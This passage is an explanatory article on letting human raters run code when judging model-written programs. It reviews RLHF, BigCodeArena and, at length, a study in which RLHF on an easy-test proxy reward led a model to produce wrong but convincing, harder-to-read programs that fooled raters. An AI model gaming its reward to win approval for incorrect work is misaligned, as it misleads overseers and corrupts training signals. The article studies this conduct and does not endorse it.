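# Letting human raters run code and tests when judging model-written programs

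## How people rate programs, and what running one can show

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write computer programs, and the companies that build them pay people to judge the results. A rater is anyone, paid or volunteer, who judges these programs. Developers use the ratings to compare models and to train them, so a mistaken rating harms the comparison or the training. Raters can easily misjudge code because a program can look right and still compute the wrong thing.

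An obvious remedy is execution access, which lets raters run the program on their own inputs or on supplied tests instead of only reading it. Researchers disagree about how much this helps. The answer depends on how training uses the ratings and on what running a program can reveal. A one-line program is enough to illustrate most of these issues.

### A program that reads well

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that takes a list of numbers, `xs`, and returns the second largest distinct number. A model answers with `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which sorts the list from smallest to largest and takes the second-to-last item. It reads like a direct translation of the request. On [3, 1, 2], the sorted list is [1, 2, 3] and the program correctly returns 2. On [5, 5, 3], the sorted list is [3, 5, 5] and the program returns 5 instead of 3. A correct version, `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, uses `set` to remove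 repeats before sorting.

A unit test pairs one input to a program with the output the program should give, called the expected output. The faulty program passes the test with input [3, 1, 2] and expected output 2, but fails the one with input [5, 5, 3] and expected output 3. Someone has to know or work out that the output should be 3 before the second test can show an error.

A false positive occurs when a rater calls a faulty program correct, and a false negative occurs when a rater calls a correct program wrong. The false positive rate is the share of faulty programs that raters approve. It needs to be read alongside the false negative rate, because a rater who rejected every program would produce no false positives but would also reject every correct program.

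Counting either error requires a standard of correctness that does not depend on the rater. Researchers usually use reference tests, a larger set of unit tests that raters never see. APPS, a collection of algorithmic programming problems, has an average of 34 unit tests per problem, which people wrote without a time limit. Researchers using APPS typically count a program as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem.

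### From a verdict to a training signal

Raters' verdicts affect a model mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes in three steps. Developers begin with a model that already answers questions. They then collect raters' preferences between alternative answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score predicting how well raters would like it. In the last step, the first model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model's score, known as the proxy reward, replaces raters in this step because paying people to judge every answer would cost too much.

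*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to collect human ratings of code, used for a public dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA. Raters with work experience in software engineering see a conversation and two candidate answers. They score the pair on a six-step scale, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), and justify the score in a sentence or two. Three to five raters judge each pair. They may use a search engine but not a language model, and they are told to check that the code has enough comments and follows an established style. The published guidelines do not mention running the code.

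Such a rater might be shown the two versions of the second-largest function, with the faulty one first. The guidelines say the strongest preference is deserved when one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, so a rater who spots the fault has grounds for +3. A rater who misses it sees two correct answers of similar quality. The guidelines recommend a slight preference for the shorter answer in a tie, so this rater would favor the faulty version, which is shorter, and label the pair −1. Wang and colleagues keep the three ratings that agree most and discard pairs on which even those three are far apart. That filter removes careless or eccentric ratings, but it cannot remove this wrong label if all three raters missed the same fault.

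The reward model then has to turn choices into scores. A common way is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired comparisons. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b).

Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If seven in ten raters prefer the faulty function, the best-fitting scores for that pair put it ahead by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If the raters split evenly, the gap is zero and training does not favour the correct version. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to rank ten models from votes on the programs they write.

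A rater who prefers one program to another has not necessarily judged it correct. Lambert points out that the answer raters choose is often just better than the alternative they were shown, and both can be wrong. The reward model also scores answers that no rater has seen, so its errors spread beyond the comparisons that caused them. If raters keep choosing short, tidy code that ignores repeated values, other programs with those traits may score well too.

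Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish whether an output is correct, whether a rater with limited time approves it, and what proxy reward it earns. Training optimises only the proxy reward. Because that reward approximates rater approval, a model can raise its score by writing correct programs or by writing wrong ones that raters are likely to approve, even if nobody intends this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* connects the general problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Past some point, a higher proxy reward can accompany worse real performance.

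Some programs can be judged without a human rater. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a checking function, such as a unit test, replaces the reward model and gives a reward when a program passes. This works when reliable tests already exist. Many user requests come without tests or call for something that tests measure poorly, such as a clear explanation or a web page that looks good, and for these developers still rely on human judgement.

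### What it takes for a run to expose an error

A rater who can run `sorted(xs)[-2]` will find its fault only if they run the program, pick an input that triggers the fault, and recognise the output as wrong.

Raters may not run a program even when they are allowed to. They may see no reason to run a one-line program that looks obviously right, and a longer program may need libraries or data files before it will start.

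Raters can easily miss the inputs that trigger the bug, because the function fails only when the largest number appears more than once alongside a smaller one. A rater testing repeated values might type [3, 3, 5], get the correct answer, 3, and conclude that the program handles repeats. A random input will probably miss the bug too. Of the 1,000 possible lists of three whole numbers between 1 and 10, 135 make the program return a wrong answer. If the numbers range up to 1,000, the share falls to about 0.15 per cent.

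Even a rater who sees the program return 5 for [5, 5, 3] still has to notice that 5 is wrong. The answer looks plausible because 5 is in the list, and "second" could well mean the other of two joint winners, as in a race. To catch the error, the rater has to remember the word "distinct" and work out the answer independently. Requests are often vaguer than this one. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the shared elements of two lists but doesn't say whether an element that occurs twice in both should appear twice in the result. Running the program can't settle this, because the expected output depends on what the user wanted. Some inputs may have no expected output, such as [5, 5], which has no second largest distinct number.

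To catch a fault by running a program, a rater must run it, choose an input that triggers the fault, and recognise the bad output, so the chances of the three steps multiply. Suppose a rater runs 90% of programs, finds a triggering input for 30% of the faulty ones they run, and recognises the bad output 80% of the time. The rater would then catch about 22% of faulty programs. Running every program would raise that only to 24%, while finding triggering inputs twice as often would raise it to 43%.

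Running a program can also produce false negatives. A rater who expects the wrong output, or enters input in a format the program was never meant to accept, may mark a correct program as wrong.

### Kinds of execution access

Studies and rating platforms let raters run code in quite different ways. In the simplest setup, the rater has an interpreter, runs the program on any input they choose, and reads the output. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes roughly this kind of access for OpenAI's contractors, who could run code and consult reference manuals during their reviews.

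A sandbox is an isolated environment where untrusted code can run without harming the rater's machine. Some sandboxes also display the program as a working application. On the platform that Zhuo and colleagues built, two anonymous models each write a program in response to a user's request. The programs appear side by side as live web pages, games or diagrams, and the user can click through them and edit their code. The platform shows neither until both have finished running, so that a faster model gains no advantage. For programs with no visual output, such as the second-largest function, it offers a plain interpreter.

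With supplied tests, someone other than the rater has chosen the inputs and usually the expected outputs, and the rater sees which tests the program passes. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, a system in which a language model writes the test and the person decides whether the test's expected output is right. The tool runs several candidate programs and looks for a discriminating test, one on which the candidates give different outputs, so that the person's answer rules some of them out. For the two versions of the second-largest function, [5, 5, 3] would be a better test input than [3, 1, 2], on which both versions give the same output. The person can also reply that the input makes no sense for the task, which would be the right reply to [5, 5].

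Wen and colleagues left raters to write their own tests. They gave each rater a problem statement, a program and a box for entering and running test cases. The rater then chose one of five answers, ranging from certain that the code was wrong to certain that it was correct.

*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents a Python editor that shows the values of a program's variables beside each line and updates them as the user edits. If the second-largest function stored its sorted list on a separate line, a rater who tried [5, 5, 3] would see [3, 5, 5] before the final 5 and would easily notice the repeated number. Trying [3, 1, 2] would show [1, 2, 3], which doesn't reveal the problem with repeated numbers.

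| Kind of access | Who picks the input | Who decides what the output should be | What the rater sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Rater | Rater | Final output or error message |
| Sandbox that renders an app | Rater, by using the app | Rater | The working app |
| Supplied tests | Author of the tests | Author of the tests | Which tests pass |
| Tool-chosen question | Tool | Rater | One input with a proposed output |
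| Rater-written tests | Rater | Rater | The program's output on each test |
| Display of intermediate values | Usually the rater | Rater | Values at each line |

### Four views

Zhuo and colleagues hold that raters must run code, because predicting a long program's behavior by reading alone is exhausting and error-prone. Others warn that running code can give raters false confidence, since a wrong program may pass the few tests they think of. Wen and colleagues found that such programs did mislead raters who could run them. A third view is that careful reading is at least as good, because a reader can consider how the program handles every possible input, while a run covers only the inputs somebody tried. A fourth view is that software should choose the tests and show what the program does, leaving the rater to judge whether that is what the user wanted. The tools of Fakhoury and colleagues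 and Ferdowsi and colleagues each partly take this approach.

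## The case for letting raters run the code

To judge a program by reading it, a rater has to work out what the computer would do at each statement, which means keeping track of every variable and knowing what each library function does. A mistake at one step usually carries over into later ones. A rater who gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices a mistake will trace 100 steps correctly only about 37% of the time, and a loop of three statements reaches 100 steps in 34 iterations. If the rater can run the program, the computer carries out the same steps in a fraction of a second without these mistakes, and the rater can observe what the program did.

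Running the code can also correct a rater's false beliefs about the programming language, which closer reading may not do. Suppose a rater is judging a program that should return the second largest number in a list, and thinks Python's `sorted` puts the largest number first. However closely they read `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, they will conclude that it returns the second smallest number and reject a correct program. If they ran it on [1, 2, 3, 4], they would see 3 instead of the 2 they expected.

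Zhuo and colleagues argue that raters must run code. They write that empirical studies confirm how often people misjudge correctness without running the code, and they cite three studies, but people did not judge whether a program was correct in any of them.

### What the cited studies tested

Détienne and Soloway (1990), in *An empirically-derived control structure for the process of program understanding*, asked expert programmers to think aloud while filling in a blank in programs, some of which broke familiar patterns. The experts normally relied on symbolic simulation (following the program's steps in general terms). When a program didn't match their expectations, they turned to other strategies, including concrete simulation (tracing the code with actual values). This supports the premise that even experts read code by simulating it. However, the study was designed to identify strategies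 and did not measure how often experts approve a faulty program.

Evidence that people are bad at working out what code does without running it comes from beginners. Lopez, Whalley and colleagues analysed the exam answers of 38 students who had just finished one semester of Java (*Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming*, 2008). The students averaged 77% on tracing tasks without loops and 48% on tasks with them. One loop went through a list of five numbers and kept the largest so far. Students had to give its result for two lists, including [20, −10, 6, −2, 0], and averaged 32%.

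The exam also included faulty programs, but students were always told that a fault was there. In one question they read two pieces of code that sometimes crashed and had to explain why. They averaged 25%, which suggests that beginners struggle to find a fault by reading even when they know it exists. Lopez and colleagues were studying whether students who trace code well also write it well, and found a correlation of 0.63 between tracing loops and writing code.

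In *Evaluating How Novices Utilize Debuggers and Code Execution to Understand Code*, Hassan, Zeng and Zilles (2024) gave 421 students in an introductory Python course a short function to explain in plain English, such as one that counts the even digits in a number. Each student randomly received either a tool that ran the function on any input and showed the output, or a debugger, which steps through a program line by line and shows its variables. Students who could simply run the function succeeded more often overall, perhaps because they could try more inputs, but the debugger helped more as the code grew more complex.

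Every student in that experiment had a tool, so it compares two ways of running code and doesn't test reading alone. Hassan and colleagues cite earlier research in which novices understood more complicated programs with such tools than without them. That research comes closest to what Zhuo and colleagues claim, but it concerns how well beginners understand a program, while a rater has to decide whether the program does what someone asked for.

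Hassan and Zilles (2022), in *On Students' Ability to Resolve their own Tracing Errors through Code Execution*, studied what happens when a program runs differently than a student predicted. They analysed ten interviews in which students first traced a program in their heads. Five students could then run it and see the output, and the other five could step through it with a debugger. One student expected the list [3, 3, 7, 7, 8] and got [3, 3, 7, 7, 8, 13]. The student had assumed that Python's `insert` overwrites an element, saw that the 13 was still in the list, and corrected the mistake.

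Students who saw only the output did not correct every mistake. Some students believed that a function continues after a `return` statement, when it stops there. Those who saw only the output noticed that their answer was wrong but blamed a different line. When a misunderstanding did not change a student's answer, neither tool led the student to correct it. A rater needs less than these students did, because a rater can reject a program for a wrong output without explaining what caused it. But the rater still needs some idea of what the output should be.

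Hassan and Zilles also mention a study by Alqadi and colleagues that, unlike the other studies, compared students who could run the code with students who could only read it. Both groups repaired errors in C++ programs. A misplaced semicolon that left a loop empty was the hardest error to fix for students who could only read, and the easiest for those who could run the program. The researchers suspected that the compiler had warned them about it. That is still a benefit of being able to run the code, but it comes from a compiler warning rather than from watching the program run.

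### How BigCodeArena collects a vote

Zhuo and colleagues put their argument into practice with BigCodeArena, a platform for comparing programs side by side. They opened it to the public in February 2025 and described it in a paper that October. It extends Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one.

A user types a request. One user asked for a web page showing 25 coloured balls bouncing inside a slowly rotating cylinder, each leaving a trail. The platform extracts the code from each model's answer, installs any libraries it needs, and runs each program in its own sandbox, with limits on time and memory in case a program never stops.

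The platform then shows both results at the same time, along with any error messages. Users can try out the programs, edit their code, and ask both models for changes. When they have seen enough, they vote for one program, call a tie, or mark both as bad. They can also give separate verdicts on qualities such as correctness, efficiency and design. The platform names the models only after the vote.

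In five months the site collected 14,123 conversations from more than 500 internet addresses. Most participants were unpaid members of the public, and 15 volunteers with programming experience added more conversations. Zhuo and colleagues kept the 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two turns and in which the code had run.

To check the quality of the votes, they gave 470 of these conversations, chosen at random, to two experts, each with more than five years of programming experience. The experts could not see the original votes, and they had to run all the code and decide within ten minutes. One agreed with the original voters 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, and the two experts agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. So experts and members of the public usually reach the same verdict when both run the programs. Because everyone ran the code, this check doesn't show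 whether people who only read it would have voted differently. Agreement also doesn't prove that a verdict is correct, because two people can miss the same fault.

### Whose judgement improved

Zhuo and colleagues measured the gain from execution with BigCodeReward, a benchmark in which language models take the place of raters. Each model judge received a user's requests and the two final programs, then chose the first program, the second, or a tie. In one run the judges saw only the code, and in the other they also saw the printed output, error messages and a screenshot. A judge's score was the share of its choices that matched the human vote, so guessing evenly among the three options would score about 33%.

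Thirteen of the fifteen judges agreed with people more often when given the results. The median change across all fifteen was a gain of 5.3 percentage points. The best judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rose from 58.7% to 66.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. Two versions of InternVL3 got worse, one falling from 57.3% to 46.8%. Both improved on problem-solving tasks, where results are mostly text, but did worse on every other kind of task, so they may have handled the screenshots badly.

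| Kind of program | Share of requests | Median change, 15 judges (points) | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, code only → with results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagrams | 3.1% | +14.1 | 56.4% → 76.5% |
| Scientific computing | 13.9% | +6.3 | 57.4% → 63.7% |
| Problem solving | 22.8% | +5.9 | 52.2% → 63.1% |
| Games | 16.0% | +5.2 | 58.8% → 68.8% |
| Web pages | 36.1% | +2.9 | 61.6% → 65.8% |
| Creative coding | 8.0% | +2.9 | 67.1% → 71.6% |

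These gains were measured for model judges, so they don't show that human raters improve too. BigCodeArena did not assign anyone to vote without running the code. Users could choose to do so, but Zhuo and colleagues removed conversations in which no code had run and did not compare those votes with the rest. Even that comparison would have been weak evidence, since users probably skip running the code more often when one answer is obviously bad.

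The benchmark's design also makes some gain likely. It scores a judge on whether it agrees with a person who had seen the programs run, so a judge that sees the same results has more of the evidence behind that person's vote. Some of that evidence has nothing to do with whether the programs are correct. If a voter preferred the prettier of two equally faulty pages, a judge with screenshots could match that vote more easily and would earn a point for doing so.

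Zhuo and colleagues also told the judges without results to concentrate on code quality, structure and theoretical correctness, and told the others to weigh the output and appearance as well. This difference in instructions may explain some of the gap. But the judges saw only a screenshot of the opening screen and could not click on anything, so the figures could understate what a person learns by using a program.

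The benchmark establishes that execution results contain information that affects people's preferences and that these models could not recover from the code. People reading the code would plausibly miss it too, but that is an inference from the behaviour of models, and a person may read code better or worse than GPT-4o did.

Zhuo and colleagues compared Chatbot Arena's coding rankings, which come from voters who mostly read answers as text, with rankings from a site where voters saw programs run. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.68, so the two groups ranked the models in a broadly similar order. The comparison is rough because the sites differ in their users and requests as well as in execution access, and any of these could account for the remaining disagreement.

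WebDev Arena, a sister site of Chatbot Arena, also let people compare working programs, but in 2025 it covered only web applications built with the Next.js framework. Its ranking correlated less well with BigCodeArena's, at 0.50. When Zhuo and colleagues used only BigCodeArena's votes on ordinary web pages, the correlation rose to 0.68. The kind of program people asked for seems to have affected the rankings at least as much as whether they could run it.

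### The near-ties

Votes on BigCodeArena often do not separate the models clearly, even though raters can run the code. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) reanalysed the 4,731 votes in January 2026, setting aside ties and counting a pair of models as a near-tie if each won between 40% and 60% of the remaining votes. On BigCodeArena, 27 of 66 pairs (41%) were near-ties, compared with 6 of 34 (17.6%) on Chatbot Arena.

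Close contests take many votes to resolve. If a model's true share of the votes differs from one half by δ, Lee estimates that the number of votes needed for a 90% chance of detecting the difference is about

n ≈ 2.63 / δ².

A 60–40 split therefore takes about 260 votes to detect and a 55–45 split more than 1,000. BigCodeArena's ten models form 45 pairs, which leaves an average of only about 105 votes for each, including ties. (Lee's total of 66 pairs must therefore include other models or count some pairs more than once.)

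Lee's explanation is that execution can verify whether a program works, but people also care about readability, efficiency, ease of maintenance and interface design. Running the program reveals some of these poorly or not at all. When both programs work, voters have to rely more on taste. The two experts who rechecked votes disagreed for a similar reason. Zhuo and colleagues report that often both programs ran successfully but handled inputs or error messages differently, and that the experts' preferences depended on how they used the programs.

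The gap between 41% and 17.6% is weaker evidence than it looks. Lee included BigCodeArena pairs with as few as 10 votes but required at least 200 for Chatbot Arena. With only ten votes, a model that would win 70% in the long run will land between 40% and 60% about a third of the time. Lee also notes that Chatbot Arena pairs with a clear winner tended to attract more votes, which would lower the share of near-ties among the pairs with at least 200. The two sites compared different models, too, and BigCodeArena's ten, all leading models of early 2025, may have been close in ability.

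Two models can nearly tie even if every vote is easy, for example when one writes better games and the other draws better charts. The experts agreed with the original votes at least 80% of the time, which suggests that many of the choices were fairly clear. Lee's figures are a good reason to collect more votes before ranking models, but they don't show that running the code failed to help raters.

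### Where a run settles most

Running a program helps most when the rater can recognise a bad result without calculating anything. With web pages, games and charts, the user is largely asking for what appears on the screen. In the bouncing-balls example, a rater who ran the program would notice at once if a ball flew out of the cylinder, while one who only read the code would have to find the fault in the collision geometry. Zhuo and colleagues describe a request for a photo gallery where both answers looked reasonable as code, but only one produced a working, attractive grid when it ran.

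The model judges' results fit this only partly. Diagrams showed by far the largest gain, but web pages showed one of the smallest. The gain for web pages may be small because a model can predict much of a simple page's appearance from its code, while a single screenshot shows little about whether the buttons work. Zhuo and colleagues describe the gains as largest for diagrams and games and smaller for problem solving, but by their figures the median gain was slightly higher for problem solving than for games.

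Human raters can interact with a running program, and BigCodeArena's logs record them doing so. One user asked for an event-planning app, then picked a date, entered a time and a video link, and checked that the form accepted a test event. After asking for a livelier design, the same user created another event and checked that it appeared in the list. Of 5,557 recorded sessions with web pages, games and other interactive programs, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. Half a minute is enough to notice a broken layout or a button that doesn't work, but it leaves little time to try unusual inputs.

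Running a program helps the rater less when the result is a number or a list, because the rater has to know the correct answer. Such programs are common on BigCodeArena, where nearly 6,000 conversations used the plain interpreter. For programs in C, C++, Go, Java or Rust, the platform instructs models to write code that needs no user input and to include example tests that print their results. The rater's first run therefore shows cases that the model chose. If a model wrote the faulty second-largest function in Java and tested it on [3, 1, 2], the rater would see a correct 2 and would have to edit the code to try [5, 5, 3].

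## The case that running code gives false reassurance

A correct output shows the rater only that the program handles one input. After a few such runs, the rater may conclude that it handles the rest. If it doesn't, running the code has made the rater more confident in a wrong verdict. Wen and colleagues provide the main evidence that this happens. They trained a model to pass easy tests, and raters who could run its programs then approved almost half of the incorrect ones. In their parallel experiment on reading comprehension, raters had nothing to run.

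### A reward built from two easy tests

Wen and colleagues wanted to see what happens when developers train a model on imperfect human approval. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they needed an automatic score that imitated a rater. In a pilot study, their raters relied heavily on tests but wrote only 2.4 per program on average and avoided complicated inputs such as large integers.

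The proxy reward was therefore just as undemanding. A program earned 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem in APPS, and 0 otherwise. To find the simplest tests, the researchers sampled programs from the model before this training and picked the two tests that the most programs passed. If APPS contained the second-largest function, [3, 1, 2] would count as a simpler test than [5, 5, 3], so the faulty `sorted(xs)[-2]` could earn the full reward.

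To check the imitation, the researchers compared the proxy reward with verdicts from real raters. The correlation was 0.59, slightly below the 0.63 between one rater's verdicts and another's. Actual correctness had a correlation of just 0.49 with the raters' verdicts. Passing two easy tests therefore predicted a rater's verdict better than being correct did, even though the rater could have run the program on any input.

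Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-Coder-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. They made a starting model by training it to imitate the reference solutions to 2,148 APPS problems. They then applied reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems, using a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, with the two tests in place of a reward model. No person judged any program during this stage, and human raters compared the starting model with the trained one only afterwards.

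### Ten students, ten minutes a program

Wen and colleagues hired 20 raters, mainly computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience. After each rater had judged ten practice programs, the researchers dropped those who submitted what looked like ChatGPT's answers and those who were too careless, such as one who typed input in the wrong format and then blamed the program. The ten who remained were probably better than a typical group of student raters, so laziness is unlikely to explain their mistakes.

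Raters had ten minutes to read each program and run their own tests. The interface blocked copying so they could not paste the code into a chatbot. Raters did not know which model had written a program, and nobody saw the same problem twice, since it would have been easier to judge the second time.

The researchers chose 250 problems and collected one program per problem from each of the two models. For 200 problems, the models were either both right or both wrong, with a balance between those outcomes. For the other 50, one model was right and the other wrong. The researchers reweighted the verdicts to estimate what raters would do with an ordinary mix of programs. They calculated the false positive rate only on problems that both models got wrong. Otherwise, if training had fixed the obvious failures, the trained model's remaining mistakes would have come from harder problems, and raters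 might have missed more of them for that reason alone.

Raters earned more for correct verdicts, and the amount depended on how sure they said they were:

| Rater's stated confidence | Pay if the verdict is right | Pay if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $9 | $1 |
| Fairly sure (75%) | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

If a rater believes a verdict has probability p of being right, claiming certainty pays 1 + 8p dollars on average, and claiming to be fairly sure pays 2 + 2p. Certainty pays more whenever p is above one sixth, so a rater who wanted to earn the most would always claim it, even when guessing. Wen and colleagues set the payments this way to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities. The verdicts are less of a worry because approving and rejecting paid the same. An "unsure" answer counted as a failure to approve.

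### More approval without more correct programs

Raters approved the trained model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often than the starting model's, but the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The raters' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and their false positive rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

Almost all the added errors were wrong programs that raters approved. Let FP be the share of all programs that are wrong but approved, and FN the share that are correct but rejected. Then

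approval rate − share correct = FP − FN

error rate = FP + FN.

Approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, while the share of correct programs barely changed. False positives (incorrect programs approved) minus false negatives (correct programs rejected) therefore grew by nearly as much as their sum, so false negatives must have stayed about the same.

The raters worked diligently, spending an average of 558 of the 600 seconds allowed on each of the trained model's programs and 540 on each of the starting model's. They also wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs, and those tests were more varied. When they approved the trained model's wrong programs, they mostly said they were fairly sure rather than certain. Wen and colleagues suggest that raters knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

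Raters who could run code also approved three in ten of the starting model's wrong programs, even though the model had been trained to imitate correct solutions, without any involvement from raters or their tests.

### How wrong programs got past the raters

Wen and colleagues used raters' written explanations of their verdicts to work out why the trained model's programs were more convincing. One reason was that the programs passed the raters' tests. In the cases they describe, the trained model's wrong programs passed every test the rater wrote, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The trained model had never seen these tests. The researchers suggest that it may have learned to predict what raters would try, but it could also have passed simply because the raters wrote easy tests and training had rewarded programs for passing easy tests.

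The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They contained fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and had higher cyclomatic complexity, a measure of how many separate paths a program's branches create. In one case, the starting model's program was clearly structured, and a rater saw without running it that it failed to handle one condition, and rejected it. The trained model's program for the same problem was a tangle of branches. Another rater could not follow its logic, wrote three tests instead, and approved it when it passed all three. The approved program passed 32.6% of the reference tests, while the rejected one passed 58.1%. Raters rely more on testing when code is hard to read, and this model's wrong programs were better at passing the raters' tests.

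Finally, the trained model made fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first. Raters often began by scanning for lines that might crash on unusual input, such as by reading past the end of a list. A program that crashes on an easy test earns no reward, so training would tend to remove the crudest of these lines, whether or not the rest of the program was right.

In one of the problems, people queue at a cinema where a ticket costs 25 roubles. Each person holds a single note of 25, 50 or 100 roubles, and the clerk starts with no money. The program must print YES if the clerk can serve everyone in order and give the right change, and NO otherwise. A correct solution has to track how many 25s and 50s are in the till.

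The starting model's program looked for change in the notes of the two people just ahead in the queue, with the line `if b[i-1] == 25 and b[i-2] == 25`. Raters rejected it after reading the code. The first person in the queue has nobody ahead, and Wen and colleagues say that the line would crash in such cases. Python treats a position of −1 as the last item in a list, so the program would more likely read the wrong person's note than crash, but the line is wrong either way. The trained model's program had no line that looked as fragile. It passed all five tests the rater wrote, and the rater approved it even though it was wrong.

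A simpler faulty program, which tracks only the total money in the till and not which notes make it up, shows how easily that can happen. It gives the right answer for every queue of one or two people, and for all but 3 of the 81 possible queues of four. The three exceptions all begin 25, 50, 50. The clerk gives the only 25 to the second person and is left with a single 50, so the total covers the third person's change but the clerk has no 25 to give. A rater would have to try that sequence, deliberately or by chance, to see the program fail.

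The published cases follow a similar pattern:

| What exposed the starting model's program | Reference tests passed: starting model | Reference tests passed: trained model | Rater-written tests the trained model passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater-written test | 0% | 26.8% | 4 of 4 |
| First rater-written test | 34.2% | 44.7% | 3 of 3 |
| Reading: a missing condition | 58.1% | 32.6% | 3 of 3 |
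| Reading: a step past the end of a list | Not given | Not given | 2 of 2 |
| Reading: the cinema queue | Not given | Not given | 5 of 5 |

Wen and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate their explanation, so the table can't show how common each kind of failure was. The measurements of code complexity are stronger evidence because they cover the models' wrong programs in general.

### Objections to the training

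A sceptic could say that the result was built in, because the researchers rewarded a model for passing easy tests and it then did so. This is partly fair, since a reward model trained on real verdicts would probably pick up more than test results. It would probably also pick up how readable the code is, because raters who can follow a program can also criticise it. The reward in this experiment did not include readability, so the model was not penalised for writing tangled code. Training on real ratings might have kept the code clearer and made it easier for raters to find faults by reading.

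But the reward was based on what raters did in the pilot, and it matched their verdicts almost as well as another rater's verdicts would have. Training on this imperfect reward seems to have made the model more misleading, since a comparison model that Wen and colleagues trained on the full reference tests misled raters far less.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll make a more damaging criticism in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the published code cut off long texts during training. On the programming task, it kept only the first 384 tokens (words or fragments of words) of each prompt, which removed part of the problem in roughly 30% to 35% of cases. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. This output limit favors dense code, because a program that runs over gets cut off and fails. The limit might therefore explain some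 of the loss of readability that Wen and colleagues attribute to training on imperfect approval.

Chandna and colleagues tested their criticism only on the reading-comprehension task, where the cuts were much more severe. Between 86% and 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and asked for reasoning before the answer, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% instead of leaving it flat. They did not retrain the programming model or repeat any of the human ratings. Wen and colleagues told them that the flaws in the reward were deliberate, because real raters also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues reply that the published paper never mentions the cuts.

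For programming, the criticism weakens one explanation more than the main result. A limit on length could make code denser, but it doesn't obviously explain why wrong programs pass tests that raters made up. The limit may still have enlarged the effect, because a model that can't see the whole problem is less likely to earn its reward with a correct program. The trained programming model is public under the title *Language Model Learns to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. New raters could judge its programs with and without a way to run them, which would settle part of this without training anything.

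The model was also small, and Chandna and colleagues measured the starting model's accuracy on APPS at 35%. Far stronger models now exist, and a model that can solve a problem can earn its reward with a correct answer instead of a wrong one.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives a formula for how much this matters. If a model is right with probability a, and a judge has false positive rate FPR and false negative rate FNR, then

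approval − accuracy = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR ≤ 1 − a.

Raters can give undeserved approval only to incorrect programs, so a model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points of it, while one that is right 35% of the time can gain up to 65. This limit is lower for a stronger model on the same problems, but it rises again when developers give the model harder ones.

Zhou tested this with language models in place of human raters. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and then trained on those judgements. When its step-by-step reasoning was suppressed to keep accuracy low, training raised the share of answers it approved from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. When it could reason step by step, it was right about 84% of the time before training, and the gap between approval and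 accuracy after training was only about 9 points. Rewarding correct answers instead of approved ones produced no such inflation.

These judges ran no code, so the result isn't direct evidence about execution access. It does reproduce the broader pattern of approval rising while accuracy doesn't, and it doesn't rely on the software that Chandna and colleagues criticised. It also suggests that the size of the effect Wen and colleagues measured depends heavily on how often their model was wrong.

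### What the ten raters can show

Ten raters is a small group. The error rate rose for nine of them, and Wen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.049 for the average rise, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Counting only the direction of each change gives a somewhat stronger result, because nine or more of ten raters would move the same way only about 2% of the time if training made no difference. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. If the researchers split the 200 balanced problems evenly, the false positive rates come from about 100 problems. If we also treat the verdicts as independent, the true rise could be anywhere from about 5 to 32 points.

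The larger gap in the evidence, which more raters would not fix, is that every rater could run every program. The experiment therefore compares two models under one set of tools. It shows that being able to run code did not protect raters from being misled by the trained model, but it can't show whether they would have done better or worse without that ability.

Raters who could only read the tangled programs might have given up and answered "unsure", which counted as not approving. They would then have approved fewer wrong programs, and probably fewer correct ones too. Or they might have trusted code they couldn't follow because it looked sophisticated, and approved even more wrong programs than raters did with tests. An experiment to tell these apart would have to assign some raters to read and others to run the same programs from both models. It would need to include the starting model's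 programs because running code could help raters judge programs with ordinary mistakes and still mislead them about programs that training has fitted to easy tests.

### Reassurance without adversarial training

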